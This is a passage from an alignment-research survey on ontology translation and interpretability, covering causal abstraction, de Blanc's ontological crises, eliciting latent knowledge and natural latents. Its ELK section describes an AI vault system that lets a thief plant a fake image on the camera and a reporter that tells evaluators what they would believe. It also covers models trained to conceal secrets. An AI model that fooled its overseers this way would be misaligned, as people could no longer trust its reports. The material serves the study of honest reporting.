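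Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also allow a score to measure how far off an algorithm is, instead of how often it is exactly right. In one of their examples, an algorithm that handles only multiples of ten stands in for ordinary addition. Suppose the translation rounds numbers down to a multiple of ten. Adding 17 and 26 and then translating gives 40, but translating first gives 10 + 20 = 30. The final digits of the two numbers add up to ten or more in 45 of 100 cases, and each such case produces an error of 10, so the average error is 4.5. The algorithm is exactly right only 55% of the time, but with an average error that small, it is very accurate for someone working with totals in the thousands.

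### What the outputs don't reveal

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests similar hypotheses, but by making swaps that should leave the network's behavior unchanged. If L₁ affects the output only by carrying x + y, then on the input (1, 2, 3) we can give L₁ its value from any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8), and the network should still output 6. If we wrongly thought that L₁ held y + z, we would choose an input whose last two digits add up to 5, such as (7, 1, 4), and the output would change to 7 + 1 + 3 = 11. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get values from random inputs. Causal scrubbing rates a hypothesis by how well the network performs after all these replacements.

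Both methods can accept an interpretation that attributes too much to the network. Suppose someone claims that L₁ keeps x and y separately and that the network adds all three digits in its last step. The predicted output after a swap is again x′ + y′ + z, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Causal scrubbing would replace L₁ only with its value from inputs that have the same x and y, so the output wouldn't change and the claim would pass that test too. Yet L₁ holds only the sum x + y, so a value of 3 could come from 1 and 2 or from 0 and 3.

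The definition of causal abstraction rules this interpretation out, because τ would have to give one state of L₁ several translations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out this kind of failure, but the accuracy score compares only outputs, so it doesn't detect the problem. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues object to interchange accuracy for this reason and argue that a test should also compare the intermediate steps directly.

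They treat the network and its interpretation as two programs with the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations at each step into the interpretation's terms, and a function γ translates those terms back into activations. Their four axioms come from two choices, whether to test a single step or everything up to a given point, and whether to compare internal states or final outputs:

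| | Translate the network's state with α and compare it with the interpretation's | Put the interpretation's result into the network with γ and compare final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All steps up to a given point | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |
| One step alone | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |

An interpretation satisfies an axiom with error ε if the comparison succeeds on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. For the claim that L₁ keeps x and y separately, α would have to recover both digits from their sum. There are 100 pairs of digits but only 19 possible sums, so α can be right for at most 19 of the 100 pairs. The claim therefore satisfies Axiom 1 only with an ε of at least 0.81.

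The axioms for single steps don't make the others redundant, because errors can accumulate. If an interpretation has ten steps and each is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole interpretation could be wrong on up to half of them.

### Two networks tested against the axioms

Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to solve 2-SAT. Each clause in a 2-SAT formula joins two statements with "or", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. For example, making a true and b false satisfies "(a or b) and (not b or c)". Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

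According to their interpretation, the network's first block turns the symbols into a list of clauses. There are only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. The second block tries out assignments using 34 neurons, each of which responds to formulas satisfied by particular assignments. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

For the first block, the translated states matched the interpretation on every test formula when "a or b" and "b or a" counted as the same clause. When the order had to match, ε rose to 0.849, which would make the interpretation mostly wrong. Ignoring the order is reasonable, since it doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfiable and has little effect on the second block, but the result depended heavily on that choice.

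The 34 neurons were harder to describe. Palumbo and colleagues tried a simple rule for each neuron, that it is active if any of certain assignments satisfies the formula, and a more complicated rule in the form of a decision tree:

| | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Error in the final output after substitution | 0.3% | 1.3% |

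The simple rules described the neurons less well but reproduced the output better. A researcher who checked only outputs would therefore have chosen the worse description of the neurons. This is a good reason to test intermediate steps, at least when the aim is to explain the network rather than replace it.

The low output errors also depended on how the researchers translated the rules back into activations. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the output error was 13.5% for the simple rules and 24.9% for the decision trees. So a yes-or-no description probably leaves out information about activation strength that the network uses.

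The other case study was a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it starts again from 0 after 112. Nanda and colleagues had proposed that it works in three steps:

1. Turn a and b into sines and cosines at five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, add up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, and choose the c with the highest total.

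A cosine is at most 1, and all five reach 1 when c is the correct answer, so the method works. Palumbo and colleagues found that the interpretation matched the network on every test input. To compare the continuous values in step 2, they counted two values as the same if both had identical effects on all later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the match failed on every input.

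The same interpretation can therefore preserve structure perfectly or not at all, depending on which differences we count. Counting only differences that affect later steps is defensible, because the others don't contribute to the computation. But this makes the check of the internal states less independent of the check of the outputs, and Palumbo and colleagues accept that it limits what their first two axioms can validate.

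### The same form with a different subject

One can also grant that a translation preserves structure and still doubt that structure determines meaning. Weatherall recounts an objection that Lawrence Sklar raised in 1982, after Clark Glymour had proposed definitional equivalence as a test of whether two physical theories are the same. The mathematics that describes a grain of pollen jostled in water also describes stock prices. If we replace "position" with "price" throughout, every theorem still holds, but the theory is now about stocks instead of pollen.

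A theory can even have a wrong translation into itself. The axioms for a strict order hold whether we read "x < y" as "x is earlier than y" or "x is later than y". Swapping the two readings turns every theorem into a theorem, and swapping them again restores the original, so the translation is faithful and loses nothing, but it gets the order of every pair of events wrong. Addition modulo 113 has the same problem. If we translate each number n as 113 − n, then 5 + 7 = 12 becomes 108 + 106 = 101, which is correct modulo 113.

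Defenders of the view reply that a correct translation must also preserve the links between a theory and observation. We check claims about pollen with a microscope and claims about prices by looking at an exchange, so a translation that turns one kind of claim into the other breaks those links. Weatherall concludes that, besides being definitionally equivalent, the two theories must at least make the same predictions, and the translation between them must preserve those predictions.

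Causal abstraction already includes a version of this reply. Before testing a hypothesis about hidden values, researchers fix what the inputs and outputs stand for. In the modular addition network, the input "5" has to stand for 5, so it can't be translated as 108. In Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' construction, the meanings of the inputs and the choice of which neurons go with which variable together determine the translation of every hidden value. The choice of neurons needs limits too, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can provably fit almost any algorithm to a network.

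The reply makes the view much more plausible, but Weatherall admits that it is hard to state precisely. To check that two theories make the same predictions, we need a way to describe the observations that doesn't already belong to either theory. In standard quantum mechanics, for example, one can measure many different quantities, and particles never have definite positions. In de Broglie and Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and every measurement is ultimately a measurement of position. Physicists widely regard the two theories as making the same predictions, but the arguments for this rely on assumptions about what measuring devices are possible.

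Theories that agree about every observation may also disagree about what exists. One version of Newton's theory has a gravitational force. Another has no such force, and bodies follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. Both predict the same motions, but several gravitational fields in the first version can correspond to one curved spacetime in the second. Glymour concluded that the two versions aren't equivalent. Weatherall argues that the answer depends on whether those fields represent different situations or the same situation described in several ways, which has to be settled before comparing the theories. The same kind of decision determined whether "a or b" and "b or a" were different states of the 2-SAT network.

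For a language model, the observations are text. Fixing the inputs and outputs ties the network's representation of Dallas to the word "Dallas", and structure can then tie it to the network's representations of Texas and Austin. A concept like deception is harder to pin down this way because no single word in the input or output marks a statement as deceptive. It is connected to text mostly through other hidden values, such as those that represent what is true and what a reader will believe. To test a translation of "deception", researchers would also have to propose and test translations of those values.

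## The view that a correct translation carries over goals and answers

On this view, a translation from an old model of the world to a new one is correct if whatever depended on the old terms, mainly goals and answers to questions, is right when stated in the new ones. Preserving every relation may be more than anyone needs. Suppose someone whose job is to keep a room at 20 degrees learns the molecular theory of heat. They have to know which arrangements of molecules count as 20 degrees, but they can ignore most of what the old theory said about temperature. The translation is good enough if they keep the room as warm as before and can still say correctly whether it is warmer than yesterday.

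This standard also shows which errors matter. For an agent that guards diamonds, a translation that confuses two kinds of dust is harmless, but one that confuses a diamond with a photograph of one is a serious error. A count of preserved relations could give both translations the same score.

### An agent told to make diamonds

The usual example is an AI system whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses this goal because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

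Suppose the agent starts with a physics in which atoms are basic objects, and later replaces it with one that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no object labeled "carbon atom". If the agent keeps looking for the old objects, it will count no diamond in any possible future and have no reason to prefer one future to another. Its designers would probably want it to count nuclei with six protons. But "six protons and six neutrons" also fits about 99% of natural carbon, and the agent can't use the old physics to choose between the two definitions, because all carbon atoms were alike in it. The ontology identification problem is to find a translation that keeps the agent pursuing the same thing in the world when its model changes.

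Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, because any physical theory has to predict those readings. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find a way to manipulate the signal.

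### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc treats each ontology as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the machine moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. The actions and signals stay the same when the agent changes ontologies, so they connect the old and new ontologies to the same world.

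Let O₀ be the old model, in which the designers specified the goal, and O₁ the new one. A map φ assigns to each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. If U(i) is the value of old state i, the value of new state j is

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

where φᵢⱼ is the probability that φ assigns to i when given j.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, we could translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. Both models should also predict similar signals. De Blanc therefore looks for the two maps that minimize

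Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. It is zero when two probability distributions agree, and it grows as the second gives less probability to outcomes the first makes likely.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs produced this translation:

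| New position | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old position | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |

The old goal gave the right end a value of 1 and every other position 0. After translation, position 5 has a value of 1 and the others 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four old positions, position 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle about 0.5. The middle gets about half the value because the old model has no exact counterpart for it, even though the agent knows exactly where it is when it stands there.

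The translation preserves the goal better than the structure. In the new model, moving right from position 3 always leads to position 4. If we go through the old model instead, position 3 becomes 2 or 3, the move leads to 3 or 4, and translating back gives position 4 with only 36% probability and position 5 with 50%. This is a serious error by the standard of the structural view, but it does no harm to an agent that cares only about the right end. Still, de Blanc used structure to choose the maps and the goal only to judge the result.

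De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes the agent keeps the same sensors, actions and time steps. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since a similar procedure might work for machines.

The method can also fail when something fools the agent's sensors. Suppose the corridor also has a spot where a painted panel looks exactly like the right end and blocks the way. If we translate this spot as "right end", the old model correctly predicts what the agent will see there and what will happen if it tries to go further. The translated goal then counts standing in front of the panel as success. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the general objection in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that if tampering makes state X look like state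 Y, de Blanc's criterion favors translating X as Y, even though the right translation is "a situation that looks like Y".

### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues develop the point with the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses, which are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate best. Those actions may protect the diamond, or they may let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

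If the predictor correctly forecasts the false picture because it has inferred that someone will tamper with the camera, its internal state must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an added part of the network that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide training answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter has to generalize from those to the rest.

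To describe what the reporter might learn, they model both the predictor and a person as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows, with a rule for how the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Two quite different reporters are then possible:

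- The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and sets the location accordingly.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
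|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief puts up a screen too slowly, then takes the diamond | Screen going up, then diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera without a trace, then takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters agree on every case that people can label correctly, so both fit the training data perfectly if the labels contain no mistakes. They differ in the last row, which is the case people need a reporter for. If people mislabel 100 training examples, the human simulator will fit the data better, because the direct translator will disagree with all 100 of those labels and the human simulator with none.

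Checking computer code raises the same difficulty. A model trained on engineers' verdicts might learn to predict whether code is correct or whether an engineer would call it correct, and the difference would matter only for bugs that engineers miss. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. The two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, but they prove that rewarding true answers may still fail to produce an honest agent. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method with no preference among agents that do equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in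 training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem shows only that such training can't guarantee honesty, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title. It doesn't show that a simulator is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that choose among agents by looking inside them.

### Attempts to favor the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues first consider better training data. The people who plan a break-in know what happened, so they could label cases that would fool other people. For example, an operator who exploits one of a hundred software flaws can label the result, while an observer might not check that flaw. But a reporter could learn to check all hundred flaws and still reason only with human concepts. It would then miss a theft that exploits an undiscovered fact about transistors.

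AI assistants could help people learn such facts. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way, so human understanding could fall behind. People might instead adopt the best predictive model that training can find. That model may have no variable for "diamond", which brings back the ontology identification problem. Some researchers doubt that such a variable would be missing, because they expect any good model of the world to contain certain concepts.

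If data can't separate the reporters, training could penalize some property that only the human simulator has, such as depending on results the predictor computes late. The predictor has to work out where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera will show, and the human simulator needs the video. But what a person will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then decides whether to steal it. The human simulator can answer "yes" as soon as the hack succeeds, while the direct translator also needs the thief's decision.

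After publishing this work, the Alignment Research Center, a research organization, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ones with their counterexamples. The last two rows below come from the contest, and the others from Christiano and colleagues:

| What training would reward | Why this might favor the direct translator | Counterexample |
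|---|---|---|
| A short description | The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | In a large enough predictor, those definitions could be longer than the model of human reasoning |
| Little computation | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be easy on the training cases, while the translator may have to consult a huge number of variables |
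| Working with only one predictor | The translator depends on the predictor's inner details, while the simulator needs only its inputs and video | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Consistency across situations | The simulator considers each case separately, so its answers may not fit together | A simulator could search for answers that pass the consistency checks |
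| Similar answers for similar internal states | As a thief puts up a screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer changes abruptly once the camera can't catch it | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" changes the state slightly and its meaning completely |
| Answers that help another AI system work out the predictor's state | The translator's answers carry information from that state | A simulator could encode the same information in answers nobody can check, for example about the far side of the Moon |

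These counterexamples are hypothetical predictors and reporters, which real networks need not resemble. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that will still work for systems far more capable than people. None of the methods in the table is guaranteed to work, but some may well work in practice. Christiano and colleagues advise training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A simulator reports only what a person would have noticed, so an alarm that people wouldn't have raised themselves deserves attention even if only a minority of reporters raise it.

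### Which questions have a right answer

On this view, a translation is correct if it gives the right answers, so the view needs a standard for which answers are right. An Alignment Forum discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, raises the difficulty that a finite set of labeled examples doesn't settle where a concept like "diamond" ends. If the concept has no true boundary, a translation can't be right or wrong about the cases the examples leave open.

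Christiano and colleagues respond by restricting the problem. They count an answer as a failure only if it would be clearly wrong to anyone who understood what had happened. This sets aside questions such as whether a carefully assembled pattern of atoms is really a strawberry, but still includes whether an object that looks like yesterday's chair is the same chair or a copy chosen to look identical. An AI system that describes the world as changing physical fields may have no variable for a chair, but it should still be able to distinguish the original chair from a ​replacement.

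This approach can also be applied to concepts from a false theory. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and the AI system's model has viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill after a party because they infected one another, Christiano and colleagues think the system should say that miasma was present, because the virus produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If someone poisoned the same ten guests, it should say that there was no miasma. They admit that the boundaries are less clear here, and they wouldn't reject a method for getting this case wrong.

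A reporter also fails only if the system "knew" the better answer, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. One of the signs they accept is that some feature of the system's computation reliably correlates with the fact in question, and that the system performs well because of this correlation. This combines evidence about when a feature is active with evidence that the network uses it.

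### Experiments with planted knowledge

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models trained to give answers that conflict with what the models have learned. In an early test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 12 datasets and fine-tuned models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*). Bob's answers are a simple stand-in for those of a mistaken person. When Bob appears, a probe that follows the model's output will be wrong, but one that tracks what the model has learned about the question should still be right.

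Mallen and colleagues found that linear probes usually recovered the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially in the middle layers. The best probe used logistic regression on contrast pairs, which are matched prompts that give opposite answers to the same question. It recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful contexts. This is encouraging because it shows that a network can contain a usable record of the right answer while outputting a wrong one, and that a simple method can read that record.

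More recent experiments use models trained to keep a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", "moon" or "flag", without revealing it. Another model learned the user's gender from examples of answers that suited a man or a woman, and learned to deny that it had this information. The prompts and training examples for these two models never state the secret outright. A third model received a hidden instruction in an encoded part of each prompt and learned never to reveal it. The researchers planted the secrets, as in the secret-word test of natural language autoencoders, so they can check any method's answer.

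People already have words for all of these secrets, so the experiments test whether a method can extract information that a model withholds, but not whether it can translate from an unfamiliar ontology. Friedl and colleagues also leave translation aside by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be those where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's state. A linear probe would be too simple to find that function. A more flexible reporter might find it, but could also construct the concept from the predicted video, as the human simulator does. To test for this, researchers would need a network that predicts well without using some ordinary concept, and a way to know the right answers in cases where people would be fooled.

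## The view that some concepts translate because the world singles them out

Some researchers think a good model of the world would probably include a variable for "diamond". They argue that the parts of the world are connected in ways that make certain variables useful to anyone trying to predict the world. If so, people and AI systems should arrive at the same variables independently, and a correct translation pairs one agent's version of each variable with the other's.

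The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that observation can't settle whether two agents are pointing to the same thing, because two models can make the same predictions with quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, accept that this can happen but doubt that it usually does. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for variables that will translate no matter how the other agent organizes its model.

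### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a latent variable, meaning one that neither of them observes directly. Call Alice's latent A and Bob's B. The theory makes two assumptions:

- Agreement: both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
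- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. For Alice, P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) P(X₂ | A), and the same holds for Bob with B.

Alice's latent may also satisfy a third condition, redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine A. That is, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂.

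The temperature of the gas in a sealed flask is roughly a natural latent. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk. The speed of the fastest molecule, which was the bad translation of temperature, fails redundancy because we can't determine it from a chunk that doesn't contain that molecule.

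Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given the two assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if A is a natural latent.

One direction has a short proof in the exact case. Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal A, so A is independent of itself given that value of B, which is possible only if A has a single value there. Each value of B therefore determines exactly one value of A.

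For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, since X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once we know X₁. If A has to be a function of every latent Bob might use, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain extra detail. If both are natural latents, each determines the other. Redundancy alone would be a weak requirement, since a constant satisfies it and translates into anything. Mediation requires A to account for everything X₁ and X₂ share, which rules out a constant unless X₁ and X₂ are independent.

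The theorem also tolerates errors, which it measures in bits. The entropy H(A | X₁) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after seeing X₁, where a fair coin flip has one bit. If neither observation leaves more than ε bits of uncertainty about A, and B fails to mediate by δ bits (a Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

H(A | B) ≤ δ + 2ε

### A coin flipped a thousand times

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. We flip it 1,000 times and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. The bias mediates exactly, because once we know it, knowing the first half doesn't help us predict the second. It is also very nearly redundant, because we can almost always infer it from either half alone. A 60% coin averages 300 heads in 500 flips and gives fewer than 250 only about once in 400,000 tries. After we see one half, the remaining uncertainty about the bias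 is about 0.00001 bits. By the theorem, any variable that Bob could use to explain the connection between the halves determines the bias to within about 0.00003 bits.

Now suppose Alice's variable combines the bias with the result of the first flip. It still mediates, but it fails redundancy, because the last 500 flips leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the first one. If Bob's variable is the bias alone, he can't reconstruct Alice's from it.

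A variable can also fail mediation. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. She records whether most of the first batch were heads. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so by the theorem, the bias determines Carol's record to within about 0.12 bits. But the record doesn't mediate between the batches, because even if we know that heads were in the majority, getting 900 heads in the first batch makes 900 in the second much more likely than 600.

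The bias of this coin is a worse natural latent than one might expect, because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly and Alice has to round it. Rounded to the nearest tenth, it has 3.4 bits of entropy, and 500 flips leave nearly half a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value, mostly when the true bias is near a rounding boundary such as 0.45. Coarser rounding would reduce this uncertainty but leave more of the connection between the batches unexplained. So "approximately natural" can cover both a nearly perfect guarantee and a fairly loose one.

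### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, but an ontology has many, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with collections of variables. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, compares it to arranging notebooks at an information desk. Clerks have to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the questions a visitor asks, and the best arrangement gives them the least to read.

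*Elementary condensation* works through a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then picked from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". If the three words are filed separately, answering a question about the first two requires reading 4 bits, because both entries include the topic. Filing the topic once, under all three words, reduces the number of bits to 3, the least possible. Filing it under only the second and third words raises the number back to 4.

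Eisenstat proved that if two arrangements reach the minimum for every question, then for any group of words, the concepts filed under that group or under any group containing it carry the same information in both arrangements. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, where one concept contains everything the observations share. The topic in the example is such a concept, since each word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it.

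The theory is less useful when the minimum can't be reached, which is usually the case. *Research directions in condensation* calls its main example artificial and says the colors at different points of a visual scene probably won't meet the strict conditions. For a random walk, it may take a few variables in one good arrangement to determine a variable in another, so the two don't match one to one. If human and AI concepts are related like this, a human word could have a correct translation that combines several AI concepts, even if no single concept matches it.

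### Whether trained networks converge

These theorems give conditions under which agents would agree, but whether real networks do is an empirical question. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. They reported that the representations of vision and language models become more similar as the models grow.

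To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model the matching texts. One measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Chance similarity on CKA grows with the number of dimensions, but chance overlap between nearest neighbors doesn't depend on model size. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models share about 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbors by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they have more chances to get a high score.

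Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of images and texts and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only similarity above what nearly all the shuffled versions reached. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods.

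The global version isn't refuted, though. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that global convergence would occur under certain conditions. The theorem covers networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. If two such networks learn from different media that depict the same world, and their pairs of views relate the same states of that world, they learn the same representation up to a rotation. But chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next word, and even for the networks in the theorem, it is a strong assumption that the pairs match.

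### Translating without examples

If two models organize texts in nearly the same way, it might be possible to translate between them without a dictionary. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage in common. It trains a translator to meet several requirements:

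- Translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from the target model's real ones.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
- Passages should remain as similar to one another after translation as they were before.

To test a translator, Jha and colleagues gave it a new embedding and checked whether the nearest of up to 8,192 candidates in the target model came from the same text. The table separates models with the same backbone (the pretrained network they are built on) from those with different backbones:

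| Test | Candidates | Accuracy, different backbones | Accuracy, same backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts like those in training | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% |
| To or from CLIP, trained on images and text | 8,192 | 0–72% | not applicable |

The first column of accuracies is more informative, because embeddings from models with the same backbone already matched almost perfectly without translation on texts like those in training. Between different backbones, untranslated embeddings gave an accuracy of zero, and the method does remarkably well there for one that uses no paired examples. The results on medical records are worse but still far above chance, which is about 0.01%.

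Jha and colleagues conclude that models share a universal structure that a translator can learn. This seems right for text resembling the training data, but the drop in performance on medical records is evidence against a translation that works everywhere. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. Removing any one of the main requirements reduced accuracy to zero in the pair they tested. The structure was therefore enough to find a good translation in these cases, but structure alone doesn't always single one out.

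### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Two models can agree because they learned from the same kind of data. If two image models both learned from photographs to identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a translator could match their "fish" variables perfectly, but neither model would have the human concept. A regularity in the photographs singled out that variable, and different photographs could have singled out another.

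Shared data is also a reason to expect language models to learn human concepts, because people used those concepts to write the text. Agreement between language models might therefore reflect human writing more than the world. Agreement between language models and vision models trained without captions is better evidence about the world, although people chose what to photograph. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to any inference from convergence between models to a single underlying reality, and warns that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

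Neighbor overlap is also a coarse test of whether models share a concept. Two models could both place photographs of a diamond and a good imitation close together, even if only one of them distinguishes the two. To show that a model shares a human concept, researchers would need to compare it with people's judgements, especially about similar-looking things that fall under different concepts.

### Concepts that don't meet the conditions

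Few everyday concepts are exact natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell say that for some observations no natural latent exists, even approximately. In the case of deception, let X₁ be what someone says and X₂ what they do afterwards. A clumsy lie might be obvious from either, but a skilled liar succeeds by making X₁ look like honest speech, so you can't tell from X₁ whether the speaker is lying, and redundancy fails.

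The defender can reply by using larger observations. We can learn much more about a coin from 500 flips than from one, and months of someone's behavior may similarly show that they are dishonest. This works better for a lasting trait than for a single lie, which may leave few traces. The defender can also appeal to the error terms, since the theorem doesn't require a perfect fit. But entropy is an average, so it can be low even when there are rare failures. If Alice's "diamond" is a yes-or-no variable and the best guess from Bob's variable is wrong in one case in a thousand, the remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.011 bits, even though an auditor may care mostly about that one case.

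The agreement assumption is also hard to meet, because an AI system worth translating may predict things that people can't. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two chosen observations, which makes the assumption much easier to meet, but the result then depends heavily on which two are chosen. If X₁ and X₂ are two frames from the vault's hacked camera, they share the picture of a diamond, which is the same whether or not the diamond is there. The theorem could then guarantee a translation of the concept that the human simulator reports rather than the one that the direct translator reports.

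### Finding the variable in a network

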